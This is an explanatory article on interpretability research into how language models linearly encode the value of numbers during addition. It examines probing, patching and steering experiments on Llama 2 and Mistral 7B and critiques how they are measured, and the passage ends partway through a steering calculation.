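# Linear encoding of numerical value in language models: the evidence from addition

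## How a language model stores a number, and what "linear" can mean

Researchers have found that language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, encode the value of numbers linearly. While a model works on an addition problem, it holds long lists of intermediate values, and a single weighted sum of the values in one list is often enough to recover roughly how large the numbers in the problem are. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) argued for this using several thousand addition problems. Other groups have since confirmed parts of the finding and also found digits arranged on circles, but they disagree about what calling an encoding "linear" implies.

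Most of these experiments use open models with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network), because anyone can download such a model and examine its internals. The results may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026.

### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits a prompt such as "What is the sum of 36 and 59?" into tokens, pieces of text that it processes as single units. Most models get their vocabulary of tokens from byte pair encoding, which works by repeated merging. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how the method starts with single characters, turns the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. This treats numbers haphazardly, so 710 may get its own token while 711 does not.

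Many developers have therefore set rules for how numbers are split into tokens. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B use one token per digit, so 36 enters as a 3 followed by a 6. Llama 3 has a token for every number from 0 to 999 (Levy and Geva, 2024, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*), so 36 enters whole. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two older models that appear often in this research, have single tokens for every number up to 361 and 557 respectively (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*).

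The way a number is split into tokens can affect whether a model adds it correctly. GPT-3.5 splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Singh and Strouse tested it on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, and it got 75.6 percent right. When they added commas to the numbers, so that the digits of 8,302,080 were grouped as 8, 302 and 080, accuracy rose to 97.8 percent.

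The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, in a table that it learned in training. The table isn't designed to place the vectors for 36 and 37 close together. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, stress that the model learns these vectors independently of the values the tokens stand for, so any information about size has to come from the way people use numbers in text.

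From there the vector passes through a stack of layers, commonly a few dozen. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Kantamneni and Tegmark write the update for position i and layer l as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a is the output of attention, the component that brings in information from other positions, and m is the output of a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at a single position. Each layer adds to what was already there, and for that reason researchers also call the running sum the residual stream.

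In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which limits where experiments on addition can find a number or a sum. In Llama 2, the hidden state at the token 3 is the same whether the number turns out to be 3, 36 or 3,600, so the whole number can only be read from its last digit onwards. In 36 + 59, the hidden state at 36 cannot depend on 59, so any representation of the sum must be at 59 or later.

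The model uses its final hidden state h at the last token to predict the next token. Every token y has an output vector u(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(h · u(y)), where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. To answer correctly, Llama 3 must give the token 95 the highest probability, while Llama 2 must produce a 9 and then a 5. The prediction step doesn't require the model to represent size, since 94, 95 and 96 are separate tokens with separate vectors. A network could in principle add correctly without representing anything like a quantity.

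### Reading a number out with a probe

A linear probe is a test for such a quantity. The researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the hidden states, and looks for weights w and a constant b such that

ŷ = w · h + b

comes as close as possible to the number in the prompt. Because the numbers in their problems vary so widely in size, Zhu and colleagues have the probe predict the log-magnitude, the logarithm of the number to base 2, instead of the number itself. For 36 that is about 5.17. The direction in which w points is the number direction: a step along it raises the probe's prediction faster than a step of the same length in any other direction.

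The fitting needs some care. A hidden state has thousands of entries, and a probe with thousands of weights can generally match a hundred examples perfectly even if the target values are random. Ridge regression holds this back with a penalty on large weights. It picks w and b to minimise

Σ (y − w · h − b)² + λ|w|²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more important safeguard is to score the probe on numbers that it never saw during fitting.

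The two standard scores for a probe are R² and Pearson correlation. R² is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean, so a perfect probe gets 1 and a probe that always predicts the average gets 0. Pearson correlation is the covariance of the predictions and true values divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it measures only whether the two rise together along a straight line. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 2, 4 and 6, the Pearson correlation is 1, while R² is 1 − 14/2 = −6.

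A probe can have a very high R² and still be imprecise when the numbers span many orders of magnitude. For example, in a test set with equal shares of numbers of each length from two to ten digits, the base-2 logarithms of the numbers have a standard deviation of about 8.6. A probe with an R² of 0.999 then has a typical error of about 0.27 in the logarithm. Since 2 to the power 0.27 is about 1.2, the probe typically misses the number itself by around 20 percent, which is accurate enough to tell thousands from millions but not to get a sum right. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report a stricter score, approximate accuracy, which is the share of numbers that the probe recovers to within 1 percent.

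Wallace, Wang and colleagues had already applied this method in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) to embeddings, the vectors that earlier language software used to represent words. They fitted linear regressions on 80 percent of the integers in a range and tested them on the rest. For integers from 0 to 50, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 3.2 with GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, and 13.9 with random vectors. For 0 to 999, it was 23 with GloVe, 64 with BERT, an early transformer model, and 275 with random vectors. The embeddings therefore encoded rough size, and a straight line captured it best over short ranges. The probes failed outside the range used for fitting. With BERT, predictions for larger numbers mostly stayed near the top of that range.

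In one of their comparisons, a small neural probe recovered numbers from 0 to 99 with an error of 2.6 from a character-level network with random weights. The error was 2.4 for ELMo, the best-known trained network of the same kind. Some of what a probe finds can therefore come from how a network takes in digits, before any training.

### Present in the model, or used by it

A hidden state on the token 36 almost certainly contains the information that the token was 36. A successful linear probe also shows that the number's size is available in a simple form, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. Belinkov (2021) explains why in *Probing Classifiers*. The researcher trains the model, freezes it, and then fits the probe to a target the researcher has chosen, so the result is a correlation between hidden states and that target and doesn't involve the model's output. *Understanding AI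 from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, therefore lists it as an improper use of probing to conclude that a model uses information because a probe can find it. The survey also lists concluding that information is absent because a probe fails, since the information can be present in another form.

To find out about use, one has to change the hidden state and watch the answer. Activation patching does this by overwriting a hidden state with one saved from a run on a different input, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it. For the running example:

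1. Run the model on "What is the sum of 36 and 59?" and note the answer, 95.
2. Run it on "What is the sum of 81 and 59?", note the answer, 140, and save the hidden state at 81 after some layer.
3. Run the first prompt again, but put the saved state in place of the one at 36.

If the answer changes to 140, later parts of the network use that position and layer for the first number. Zhu and colleagues measure the effect as |o* − o| / |o′ − o|, where o is the original answer, o′ is the answer to the other prompt and o* is the answer after patching. Here an answer of 140 gives an effect of 1, and an unchanged answer of 95 gives 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead measure how much the patch raises the model's score for the other prompt's answer.

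Patching swaps everything the hidden state holds about 81, including its size, its digits and the fact that it is odd. A strong effect therefore shows where the model stores the number, but not in what form. Barez and colleagues describe a narrower version that replaces only the component of the hidden state along the probe's direction. This comes much closer to testing whether the model encodes the number's value along that direction.

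Steering is the other common intervention. It adds a chosen vector while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

where d is the number direction scaled to length 1, that is w/|w|, and α is the size of the push. The layers themselves work by adding vectors to the residual stream, so the operation is not an alien one. The push raises the probe's own prediction by α|w| as a matter of arithmetic, which is no evidence of anything. The evidence, if there is any, is in whether the model now writes a larger number. And when the probe predicts the log-magnitude, equal pushes ought to multiply the number by equal factors, which is a rather different thing from adding equal amounts.

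Researchers can also delete the direction, replacing h with h − (h · d)d, and see whether the model gets worse at its task. A drop in performance suggests that the information mattered. Barez and colleagues caution that the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

### Three claims that share one word

When someone writes that a model encodes numbers linearly, they may have any of these in mind:

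- Linear readout: some weighted sum of the hidden state's entries recovers some function of the number, perhaps its value, perhaps its logarithm.
- Even spacing: equal steps in value are equal steps in the hidden state, so that going from 36 to 37 adds the same vector as going from 1 to 2.
- Computation along the line: the model gets its answer by moving the hidden state along the number direction.

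Even spacing guarantees a linear readout of the value, but a perfect linear probe does not guarantee even spacing. Suppose a toy model's hidden state has a single entry, which stores each number x from 1 to 99 as h = log₂ x. A linear probe for the log-magnitude is then perfect, with weight 1, constant 0 and an R² of 1. The spacing is still uneven, since the step from 1 to 2 has length 1 and the step from 36 to 37 has length 0.04.

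The toy can also add without moving along its line. Starting at the position of 36 and moving further by the stored value of 59 gives log₂ 36 + log₂ 59, which is the position of their product, 2,124. But the toy's next layer could be a lookup table that lists the correct sum for each pair of stored values. Every answer would then be right, and the probe would still be perfect. If we placed the 99 numbers on the line in random order and rewrote the table to match, the answers would be exactly the same, so the addition doesn't depend on the order that the probe detects.

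When a hidden state has more than one entry, even a perfect readout of the plain value doesn't determine how the numbers are spaced. If the hidden state consists of x and a point that goes round a circle once every ten numbers, the first entry gives x exactly, but each step from one number to the next points in a slightly different direction from the last. Real models do have circles of this sort, and researchers disagree about whether the models space numbers evenly or logarithmically along the line.

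The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its hidden states, so that projecting a state onto the direction measures how much of the concept is present, and adding more of the direction produces more of the concept in the output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the phrase to a 1976 cognitive science paper about people arranging numbers on a mental line; its current sense spread after 2022. The strong version, that all features are directions, looks false because some models place the days of the week on a circle. The weaker claim that some features are directions is hard to refute. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation becomes testable only once its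 author has specified the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proves a connection between good probes and good steering vectors, but only for concepts with two values, such as male and female, and, as Lee and colleagues point out, only for the last layer. A number can take many values, and the probing and patching experiments cover all the layers, so the proof does not guarantee that a good probe for a number gives a good steering vector.

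Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. For example, a hidden state might have two entries, x + u and u, where x is the number and u is something unrelated, such as the number's position in the sentence. The perfect probe for x subtracts the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But raising x by 1 without changing u adds (1, 0) to the hidden state. Steering by adding the probe's weights instead raises x by 2 and lowers u by 1, so if the model's answer changes, either change could be responsible.

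## Reading numbers from 9,000 addition problems with linear probes

Earlier studies of arithmetic inside language models had mostly used numbers that fit into one token. Zhu and colleagues wrote 9,000 addition problems with numbers of up to ten digits, ran three open models on them, and fitted a linear probe at every layer. The probes reached an R² close to 1 from the first layer onwards, but the numbers differ so much in length that a formula using only the digit count would score 0.990. Their other measurements give stronger evidence that hidden states hold a number's value.

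Zhu, Dai and Sui released the work in 2024 as *Language Models Understand Numbers, at Least Partially* and later renamed it *Language Models Know the Value of Numbers*. It appeared at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in January 2025 as *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. The titles differ quite a bit in meaning, but the addition problems and the probing method stayed the same.

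### The problems and the probes

Every problem has the form "Question: What is the sum of 36 and 59?", followed by "Answer:". There are 1,000 problems for each length from two to ten digits, and both numbers in a problem have the same length. For numbers of up to four digits, Zhu and colleagues listed all possible pairs and sampled from them. For longer numbers, they drew both at random. They used 7,200 problems to fit the probes, 900 for validation and 900 for testing.

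The split is by problem, so the same number can appear in both the training and test sets. There are only 90 two-digit numbers, so the roughly 800 two-digit training problems use each of them as the first number about nine times. A hidden state can't depend on later tokens, so the one at the end of 36 is identical in "36 and 59" and "36 and 81", and a test problem can contain an exact copy of a hidden state from the training set. If the split was random, practically all the two-digit first numbers in the test set also appear as first numbers in the training set, along with about 59 percent of the three-digit ones and few of the longer ones. By this rough count, the overlap covers nearly a fifth of the first numbers in the test set.

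The models are Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, all without further training. Each uses one token per digit, so a ten-digit number takes ten positions. Accuracy drops sharply at six digits for all three models, especially the two Llama models, and Llama 2 7B gets almost every ten-digit problem wrong.

At each layer, Zhu and colleagues fitted separate probes for three quantities:

- the first number, at its last digit;
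- the second number, at its last digit;
- the model's own answer, at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of it.

The target for the last of these is whatever the model goes on to write, whether or not it is the correct sum.

The probes use ridge regression with penalty strength λ = 0.1. The target in every experiment is the base-2 logarithm of the number, which Zhu and colleagues chose for numerical stability. With plain values, the regression would in effect ignore short numbers, because an error of 1 percent on a ten-digit number could add as much as 10¹⁶ to the sum of squares, while predicting 0 for 36 would add only 1,296.

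Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, writes that Zhu and colleagues found that linear targets suit the probes better than logarithmic ones, but they did not compare the two. "Linearly" in their title refers to a linear readout of the logarithm, not to even spacing of the numbers.

### High R², low precision

For both input numbers, R² lies between roughly 0.97 and 1 at every layer, and the Pearson correlation is similarly high. Both scores dip a little in the late layers.

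The probes do much worse on approximate accuracy, which allows an error of 1 percent. For 36, the prediction has to correspond to a value between 35.64 and 36.36. Zhu and colleagues report that fewer than half of the predictions pass at any layer. In their plots, the best layers reach about 35 percent for the first number and 20 percent for the second.

Under the original title, Zhu and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of numbers that the probe recovers exactly after rounding. This share was below 5 percent at every layer. Two-digit numbers make up 11 percent of the dataset, so the probes must have missed more than half of them, a poor result for numbers that also occur in the training set.

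The two Llama models have almost identical curves for the input numbers, although one has nearly twice as many parameters as the other. Mistral 7B scores higher and is also the best of the three at addition. In the version of the paper with the original title, Zhu and colleagues found that Mistral keeps its precision in deep layers, while the Llama models lose theirs. They conclude that the ability to encode numbers correlates with mathematical ability, but three models from two families are weak evidence for this.

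Zhu and colleagues also looked for "math dimensions", a few entries of the hidden state that hold most of the information about numbers, but found none. After the earliest layers, the probe's weights are all close to 0, so they infer that the information is spread evenly over the hidden state. However, ridge regression penalises large weights and so tends to spread the weight over entries that carry similar information. The near-zero weights may therefore be partly due to the method.

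### What the digit count alone predicts

How much of the high R² comes simply from the number of digits? Zhu and colleagues don't report this, but it follows from the design of their dataset. A number x with d digits can be written as x = u × 10^(d−1), where u lies between 1 and 10. For 36, d is 2 and u is 3.6. Taking logarithms gives

log₂ x = (d − 1) · log₂ 10 + log₂ u

The first term depends only on the digit count. With lengths from 2 to 10 equally common, the variance of d is 6.67, and multiplying by (log₂ 10)², which is 11.04, gives a between-length variance of 73.6. The second term describes where a number lies among others of the same length. For numbers drawn at random, its variance is 0.72. A formula that uses the digit count and nothing else therefore has an R² of

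73.6 / (73.6 + 0.72) ≈ 0.990

Such a formula would predict about 47,500 for every five-digit number, whether 10,000 or 99,999. The fitted probe does worse than this formula at any layer where its R² is below 0.990.

The same calculation shows what a little more information would add:

| Information used | R² | Typical error | Numbers within 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit count | 0.990 | 80 percent | about 1 percent |
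| Digit count and first digit | 0.9998 | 9 percent | about 11 percent |
| Digit count and first two digits | 0.999998 | 1 percent | over 80 percent |

R² is nearly the same in these cases, but approximate accuracy differs clearly. If the errors follow a bell curve, a probe with an R² of 0.999 predicts only about 4 percent of numbers to within 1 percent. It would need an R² of about 0.999994 to predict half of them that closely.

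The probes' best score for the first number, about 35 percent, is far above the 1 percent that knowing only the digit count would give. It falls between the scores for knowing one digit and knowing two. The hidden states therefore contain a good deal of information about the number's value, and the probes extract roughly its length, its first digit and part of its second. The score is an average, and the probes may well be more precise for short numbers than for long ones.

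Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found the same limit with probes for the base-2 logarithm. They gave models pairs of numbers, one in ordinary notation and one in scientific notation. Their probe on Mistral 7B had an R² above 0.998. But when two numbers were within about 15 percent of each other, comparing the probes' predictions identified the larger number no better than guessing across seven open models.

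The high R² for the model's own answer needs the same correction. Both numbers in a problem have the same length, which nearly determines the size of their sum. If every answer were correct, a formula using only that length would have an R² of about 0.996. This is higher than for the inputs themselves, because the sum of two random numbers varies less, relative to its size, than a single number does.

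Some independent evidence suggests that hidden states reflect more than length. Cacioli took 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and measured the distances between their hidden states in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Differences in log-magnitude explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in these distances, while differences in digit count explained 8 to 15 percent. The numbers have at most four digits, so length was less likely to dominate than in Zhu and colleagues' dataset. The measurement also doesn't depend on a fitted probe. Cacioli also fit probes, but with 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers, they had an R² of exactly 1 at every layer, so they couldn't be used to compare layers.

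### How the predictions change from layer to layer

Zhu and colleagues plotted the probe's prediction for the first number against its true value at three layers of Llama 2 7B. The plots show the importance of length. At layer 0, the first layer after the token vectors, the points form horizontal lines because numbers of the same length get much the same prediction, as they would from the digit-count formula. At layer 10 the points lie close to the diagonal, so the probe also separates numbers of equal length. By layer 30, close to the end of the network, the points have scattered, with errors of similar size throughout the range.

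Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a rough estimate based on how many tokens the number has and refines it over the following layers. The plots fit this account, but they would look the same if the early layers held the digits in a form that a linear probe can't combine. At the last digit of a number, information about the earlier digits has to come through attention, and layer 0 has had only one round of that. The probe may predict poorly there because this information hasn't reached the last digit yet, or because it has but the network hasn't yet encoded the number's value linearly.

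In these models the digit count is the same as the token count, so their results can't separate the two. The 2026 study *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* tested six models for a jump in their hidden states between one-digit and two-digit numbers. In four of them, the token count also changes between 9 and 10. In the Llama model it doesn't, and the jump was still strong. A change in the written form is enough to produce the jump, though a change in the number of tokens can make it larger.

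### Prefixes and later tokens

A model that uses one token per digit processes 12345678 as a growing prefix, first 1, then 12, then 123. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the hidden states track the value of this prefix. They took addition problems with eight-digit numbers and fitted probes at each digit to predict the logarithm of the prefix so far. At the 3, for example, the target is the logarithm of 123.

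This is a better test than the main experiment because the probes can't use a number's length to predict its value. All prefixes at a given position have the same number of digits, so a formula that used only the digit count would have an R² of 0. The correlations are still above 0.998 at every position and layer in all three models. Among numbers of the same length, the first digit alone would give a correlation of about 0.988, so the probes must also be using later digits for the longer prefixes.

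R² varies much more than the correlation. At the worst combination of layer and position, it drops to about 0.5 for Llama 2 7B, 0.6 for Llama 2 13B and 0.2 for Mistral 7B. An R² of 0.5 with a correlation above 0.998 means that the predictions are almost a linear function of the true logarithms, but shifted or stretched relative to them. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the predictions are off in this way. They report that approximate accuracy falls considerably as the prefix gets longer, though less so for Mistral 7B, and that the models' accuracy at addition also falls with length.

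The numbers also remain readable at later tokens. Zhu and colleagues fitted probes at the word "and", the question mark and the tokens of "Answer:", and could recover the first number from all of these positions. They could recover the second number from its own last digit onwards. They interpret the larger errors at the final token as a sign that the model no longer keeps the inputs once it has computed the sum. The inputs may instead still be there, but be harder to read with a linear probe because the answer now takes up much of the same space. In their patching experiments, most of these later copies hardly affected the answer.

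### Reading the answer, and adding the probed numbers

The probes for the model's answer differ more between models than the probes for the inputs. Zhu and colleagues plotted the results for layer 10 in an earlier version of their paper, under its original title. For Llama 2 7B, the probe couldn't recover the answers to problems with long numbers, and those answers looked close to random. For Llama 2 13B, the probe recovered them roughly, and for Mistral 7B, its predictions nearly matched the model's answers. This suggests that the smaller Llama model encodes long inputs about as well as the larger one but makes less use of them. Alternatively, erratic answers may be hard for any probe to predict, since the model may not have computed their later digits by the end of the prompt.

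To examine where mistakes come from, they also tested the models on 10,000 additional problems with eight-digit numbers and kept only those that a model got wrong. They compared the model's answer with the sum of the two numbers the probes recovered. Both Llama models sometimes gave answers far from this sum. Such outliers were less common for the 13B model than for the 7B model, and rarest for Mistral 7B.

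The sum of the two probed numbers was never exact, but on average it was much closer to the correct answer than the models' own answers were. Zhu and colleagues see this as a possible way to keep a model's errors within reasonable limits. But the comparison makes the probes look better than they are, because even a rough estimate can be closer than the answer of a model that gets the number of digits wrong. The digit-count formula would estimate the sum of any two five-digit numbers at about 95,000, which is never wrong by more than a factor of five. A language model that drops a digit or adds one is wrong by about a factor of ten.

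### Would a nonlinear probe do better?

Low approximate accuracy could mean that the models store numbers imprecisely, or that they store them precisely in a form that a straight line can't capture. To find out, Zhu and colleagues fitted probes with a small neural network in place of the weighted sum:

ŷ = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Probes with a 256-entry middle layer and ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, had no clear advantage over the linear ones. Under the paper's original title, Zhu and colleagues described the ReLU probes as performing worse throughout. They conclude that models encode the value of numbers linearly, or nearly so.

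The comparison shows that a generic nonlinear probe of this size, fitted to this amount of data, does no better than a linear one. It is weaker evidence about how the model stores numbers. A nonlinear probe of this kind can reproduce any weighted sum, so the best possible one is never worse than the best linear probe. When it scores worse, the fitting must be the cause. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, the nonlinear probe has over a million weights, and Zhu and colleagues had 7,200 problems to fit them with. With so little data, the probe is unlikely to learn an intricate code for ten-digit numbers, even if the model has one.

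Later results support this objection. Levy and Geva also failed to recover exact values directly from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, but did much better with circular probes, which read each digit as an angle. The models did encode the values more precisely, but in a form that neither a linear probe nor a small general-purpose network had recovered.

Zhu and colleagues mention that models might use an encoding that is close to linear but not identical to it, such as floating-point numbers. Floating-point format stores a number's leading digits separately from an exponent that sets its size. A probe that could read the exponent well but the leading digits only roughly would produce much the same scores as theirs, with a very high R² and a modest share of numbers within 1 percent.

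They repeated the main experiment with subtraction, always subtracting a smaller number from a larger one, and found similar trends in all the scores. This is expected for the input numbers, since the two kinds of prompt differ by only a few words. They left out multiplication and division because the models were so bad at them. Even with five-digit numbers, multiplication accuracy was about 0.

### What the random-number control rules out

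A probe with thousands of weights might find patterns that have nothing to do with the model. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues generated a random number for each problem, with as many digits as the two real ones, and fitted probes to predict it from the same hidden states. The model never receives this number. The probes for the real numbers did consistently better, which they take as proof that the hidden states encode those numbers.

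Giving the random number the same length as the real one was a good decision, because the digit count then helps a probe predict both equally. Length therefore can't explain why the probes do better on the real number. The hidden states must carry information about it beyond its length.

The comparison also shows that a high R² proves little. For Llama 2 7B, the largest gap in mean squared error between the random number and the real number is about 2, in squared base-2 logarithm units. If the probe for the real number is nearly exact at that point, the error for the random number is also about 2. The total variance is 74.3, so the R² would be about 0.97 for a number that the model has never encountered. For Llama 2 13B, where the largest gap is about 6, the R² would be about 0.92.

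These errors are larger than the 0.72 that the digit-count formula would give, which suggests overfitting. With 7,200 training problems and 4,096 weights, a probe partly fits the noise in the random numbers, which increases its error on the test set. A standard formula for unpenalised regression gives an error of about 0.72 × 7,200 / (7,200 − 4,096), or 1.7, close to the gap for Llama 2 7B. So part of the gap comes from the probe overfitting to noise rather than from how well the model encodes the real number.

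The second number provides a similar check. Before it appears in the prompt, Zhu and colleagues' probes predict it about as badly as they predict the random number. At that point they can use only the length of the first number, which is always the same.

The idea of testing probes on random targets comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), but its control works differently. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that label words with their part of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed by memorising each word's label. A linear probe labelled 97.2 percent of words correctly in the real task and 71.2 percent in the control. A small neural probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The neural probe's high score in the real task was much weaker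 evidence about the hidden states than the linear probe's, because the neural probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well.

Zhu and colleagues drew a new random number for every problem, so a probe had nothing to memorise and could beat the digit-count formula on test problems only by luck. This makes their control a sound check for false positives, but it doesn't measure how easily a probe could learn an arbitrary assignment of values to numbers, as Hewitt and Liang's control was designed to do.

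A hidden state could hold the digits merely as labels, without encoding that 8 is more than 3. If the ten possible first digits correspond to ten sufficiently distinct vectors, a linear probe can assign any value to each of them, including the right one. Using the first digit as well as the digit count would remove about 98 percent of the error left by using the digit count alone. The probe would then appear to read a quantity from the hidden state when it had constructed that quantity from labels.

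A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would scramble the digits consistently, for example by turning every 3 into an 8 and every 6 into a 1, so that the target for 36 becomes the logarithm of 81. If a probe predicted the scrambled numbers as well as the real ones, its success would show only that the hidden state identifies the digits. If it did clearly better on the real numbers, that would be evidence that the model arranges digits by size.

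The random-number control also doesn't show that the models learned their encoding in training. To show that, Zhu and colleagues would have had to fit the same probes to a network with random weights. In earlier experiments by Wallace and colleagues, such a network did nearly as well as a trained one on numbers up to 99.

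## Changing a sum by pushing along the number direction

Zhu and colleagues changed a model's hidden states to test whether it uses the numbers their probes recovered. Replacing the state at one digit changed the sum exactly as if that digit had been different. Pushing the state at the end of the prompt along the number direction made the model write a larger answer in up to 73 percent of problems. But when they tried to make it write a particular larger number, the answer stayed the same.

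All of these experiments use Mistral 7B and four-digit addition problems, most of which the model gets right.

### Replacing the hidden state at one digit

Zhu and colleagues ran each problem a second time with 9999 as the first number, then patched in the states from that run one at a time. The effect of a patch is therefore the change it causes in the answer, as a share of the change that replacing the first number with 9999 would cause.

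The worked example is 5678 + 1234, patched at layer 8. The normal answer is 6912. With 9999 as the first number, the answer is 11233, which is 4321 more.

| Digit patched | New answer | Sum it matches | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 | 0.0002 |

The four changes (4000, 300, 20 and 1) add up to exactly 4321. The second row shows that the model also does arithmetic with the new digit. Normally the hundreds column is 6 + 2 plus a carried 1, which makes 9, so there is nothing to carry. With a 9 in place of the 6, the column adds up to 12, and the thousands digit of the answer correctly rises from 6 to 7.

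This is puzzling because probes can read the whole prefix at each digit. In the run with 9999, the hidden state at the last digit encodes about 9999, not just the final 9. If the model took the first number from that state, patching it should have given 11233, but it gave 6913. Similarly, the state at the third digit encodes about 999, but patching it changed only the tens.

The patch at the 5 supports the same conclusion. By layer 8, the state at the final 8 already encodes roughly 5678, and the patch does not change that state. The answer still rose by the full 4000, so the later layers must have taken the thousands digit from the 5's position.

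Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model recomputes the value at every new position without using the values it encoded earlier. A simpler explanation is that the model collects each digit from its own position and adds column by column, in which case the size of the prefix is a by-product that the addition doesn't need. Either way, the probes recover a different quantity at an input digit from the one the patch carries into the sum. This evidence comes from only one worked example at one layer, in a model with one token per digit. Zhu and colleagues also found that patching the last digit in early layers has a larger effect than its place value would predict, which they couldn't explain.

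### From the digits to the last token

Patching the tokens that aren't numbers, such as "and", had almost no effect, although probes can read the first number from them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model stores these copies of the number without using them. Their measure, which they describe as a qualitative guide, is too coarse to settle this by itself, because a patch that correctly changes the units digit also scores close to 0.

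The last token of the prompt is the exception. Before layer 14, patching the digits has a large effect and patching the last token has little. After layer 20, the reverse is true. Between layers 14 and 20, the information that determines the answer moves to the last token.

In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) found a much sharper transition with a stricter measure. Yan gave Llama 3 8B three-digit additions whose answers are single tokens, and counted a patch as successful only if the model then wrote exactly the other problem's sum. Patching the last token never succeeded up to layer 16 and always succeeded from layer 17. Patching all the other tokens succeeded about 99 percent of the time up to layer 16 and almost never afterwards. When Yan switched off attention from layer 18 to the end, at least 99.9 percent of the answers were still correct, so by then the last token no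 longer needs information from the rest of the prompt.

Patching the last token replaces its entire hidden state, so the patching results don't show that the model stores the sum along a number direction. Zhu and colleagues tested this by steering the hidden state along such a direction.

### Pushing the answer upwards

At each of six consecutive layers, the researchers took the number direction d from the probe for the model's own answer, fitted at the last token of the prompt. They pushed the hidden state at each layer along that layer's d with strength α = 2, and repeated this for every token the model generated. A trial on one of the 1,000 test problems counted as a success if the model's answer was larger than it was without the push.

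The best success rate was 0.73, from pushing at layers 14 to 19. With five layers, the best rate was 0.698, and pushing at only a few layers had much less effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the other layers may repair the damage when only a few are changed, as researchers have seen in other networks. But each push also stays in the residual stream, so pushing at more layers makes the total push stronger. By layer 19, the six pushes have a combined length of 12 if their directions all agree and about 4.9 if they are perpendicular to one another.

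For 2936 + 3519, which the model normally answers correctly with 6455, the result depended on the layers:

- at layers 0 to 5, the model wrote gibberish;
- at layers 14 to 19, it wrote 12515;
- at layers 25 to 30, it still wrote 6455.

Zhu and colleagues think that the encoding isn't fully developed in the early layers and that the late layers no longer use it. The relative size of the push could also explain the result. Hidden states in such models generally get longer from layer to layer, so a push of length 2 is a large disturbance near the start and a small one near the end. Yan scaled some edits to the typical size of the difference at each layer to make layers comparable. Zhu and colleagues used the same α at every layer, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

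The success rate of 0.73 should be compared with a baseline of about 0.5. Any larger number counts as a success, however wrong, so a disturbance that replaced the answer with an arbitrary number of similar size would succeed about half the time.

The two baselines were a push along the hidden state itself (the "null" intervention) and a push along a random direction. Zhu and colleagues report that steering beat the null baseline by a large margin. But the null push only lengthens the hidden state, and Mistral rescales hidden states to a standard length before each layer processes them, so this push should change very little. A random direction is a fairer comparison. An even better one would be the direction of a probe fitted to something else the model represents that is unrelated to numerical size.

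Answer length is another complication, because the direction may largely mean "more digits". In the probes' training problems, the digit count alone nearly determines the size of a correct answer. The change from 6455 to 12515 fits this explanation, but extra digits can't explain every success if the test problems were a random sample. About 40 percent of them would then have four-digit sums and the rest five-digit sums, so adding a fifth digit to every four-digit answer would give a success rate of only 0.4. The other successes must have come from problems whose sums already had five digits.

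The most persuasive result came when Zhu and colleagues also tried α = −2, which should make answers smaller, and found a similar pattern of success across layers. If disturbing the model simply tended to produce large numbers, reversing the push wouldn't help to produce small ones. So the direction seems to be related to the size of the answer.

This direction represents the size of the answer rather than the sizes of the two numbers being added. It came from the probe for the model's output, and the push was applied at the end of the prompt, where it works best at about the layers in which the result arrives. A model could add digit by digit, store a rough estimate of the result alongside the digits, and respond to this push in the same way. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the model uses the magnitudes of 2936 and 3519 to compute their sum.

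### Shifting an answer and setting it

Making an answer larger is much easier than making it a chosen number. If the number direction worked like a dial, a researcher could calculate how far to turn it. To raise the probe's prediction by an amount δ, the shortest possible step is

Δh = δ · w / |w|²

because w · Δh is then exactly δ. For a probe of the base-2 logarithm, δ = 1 should double the answer.

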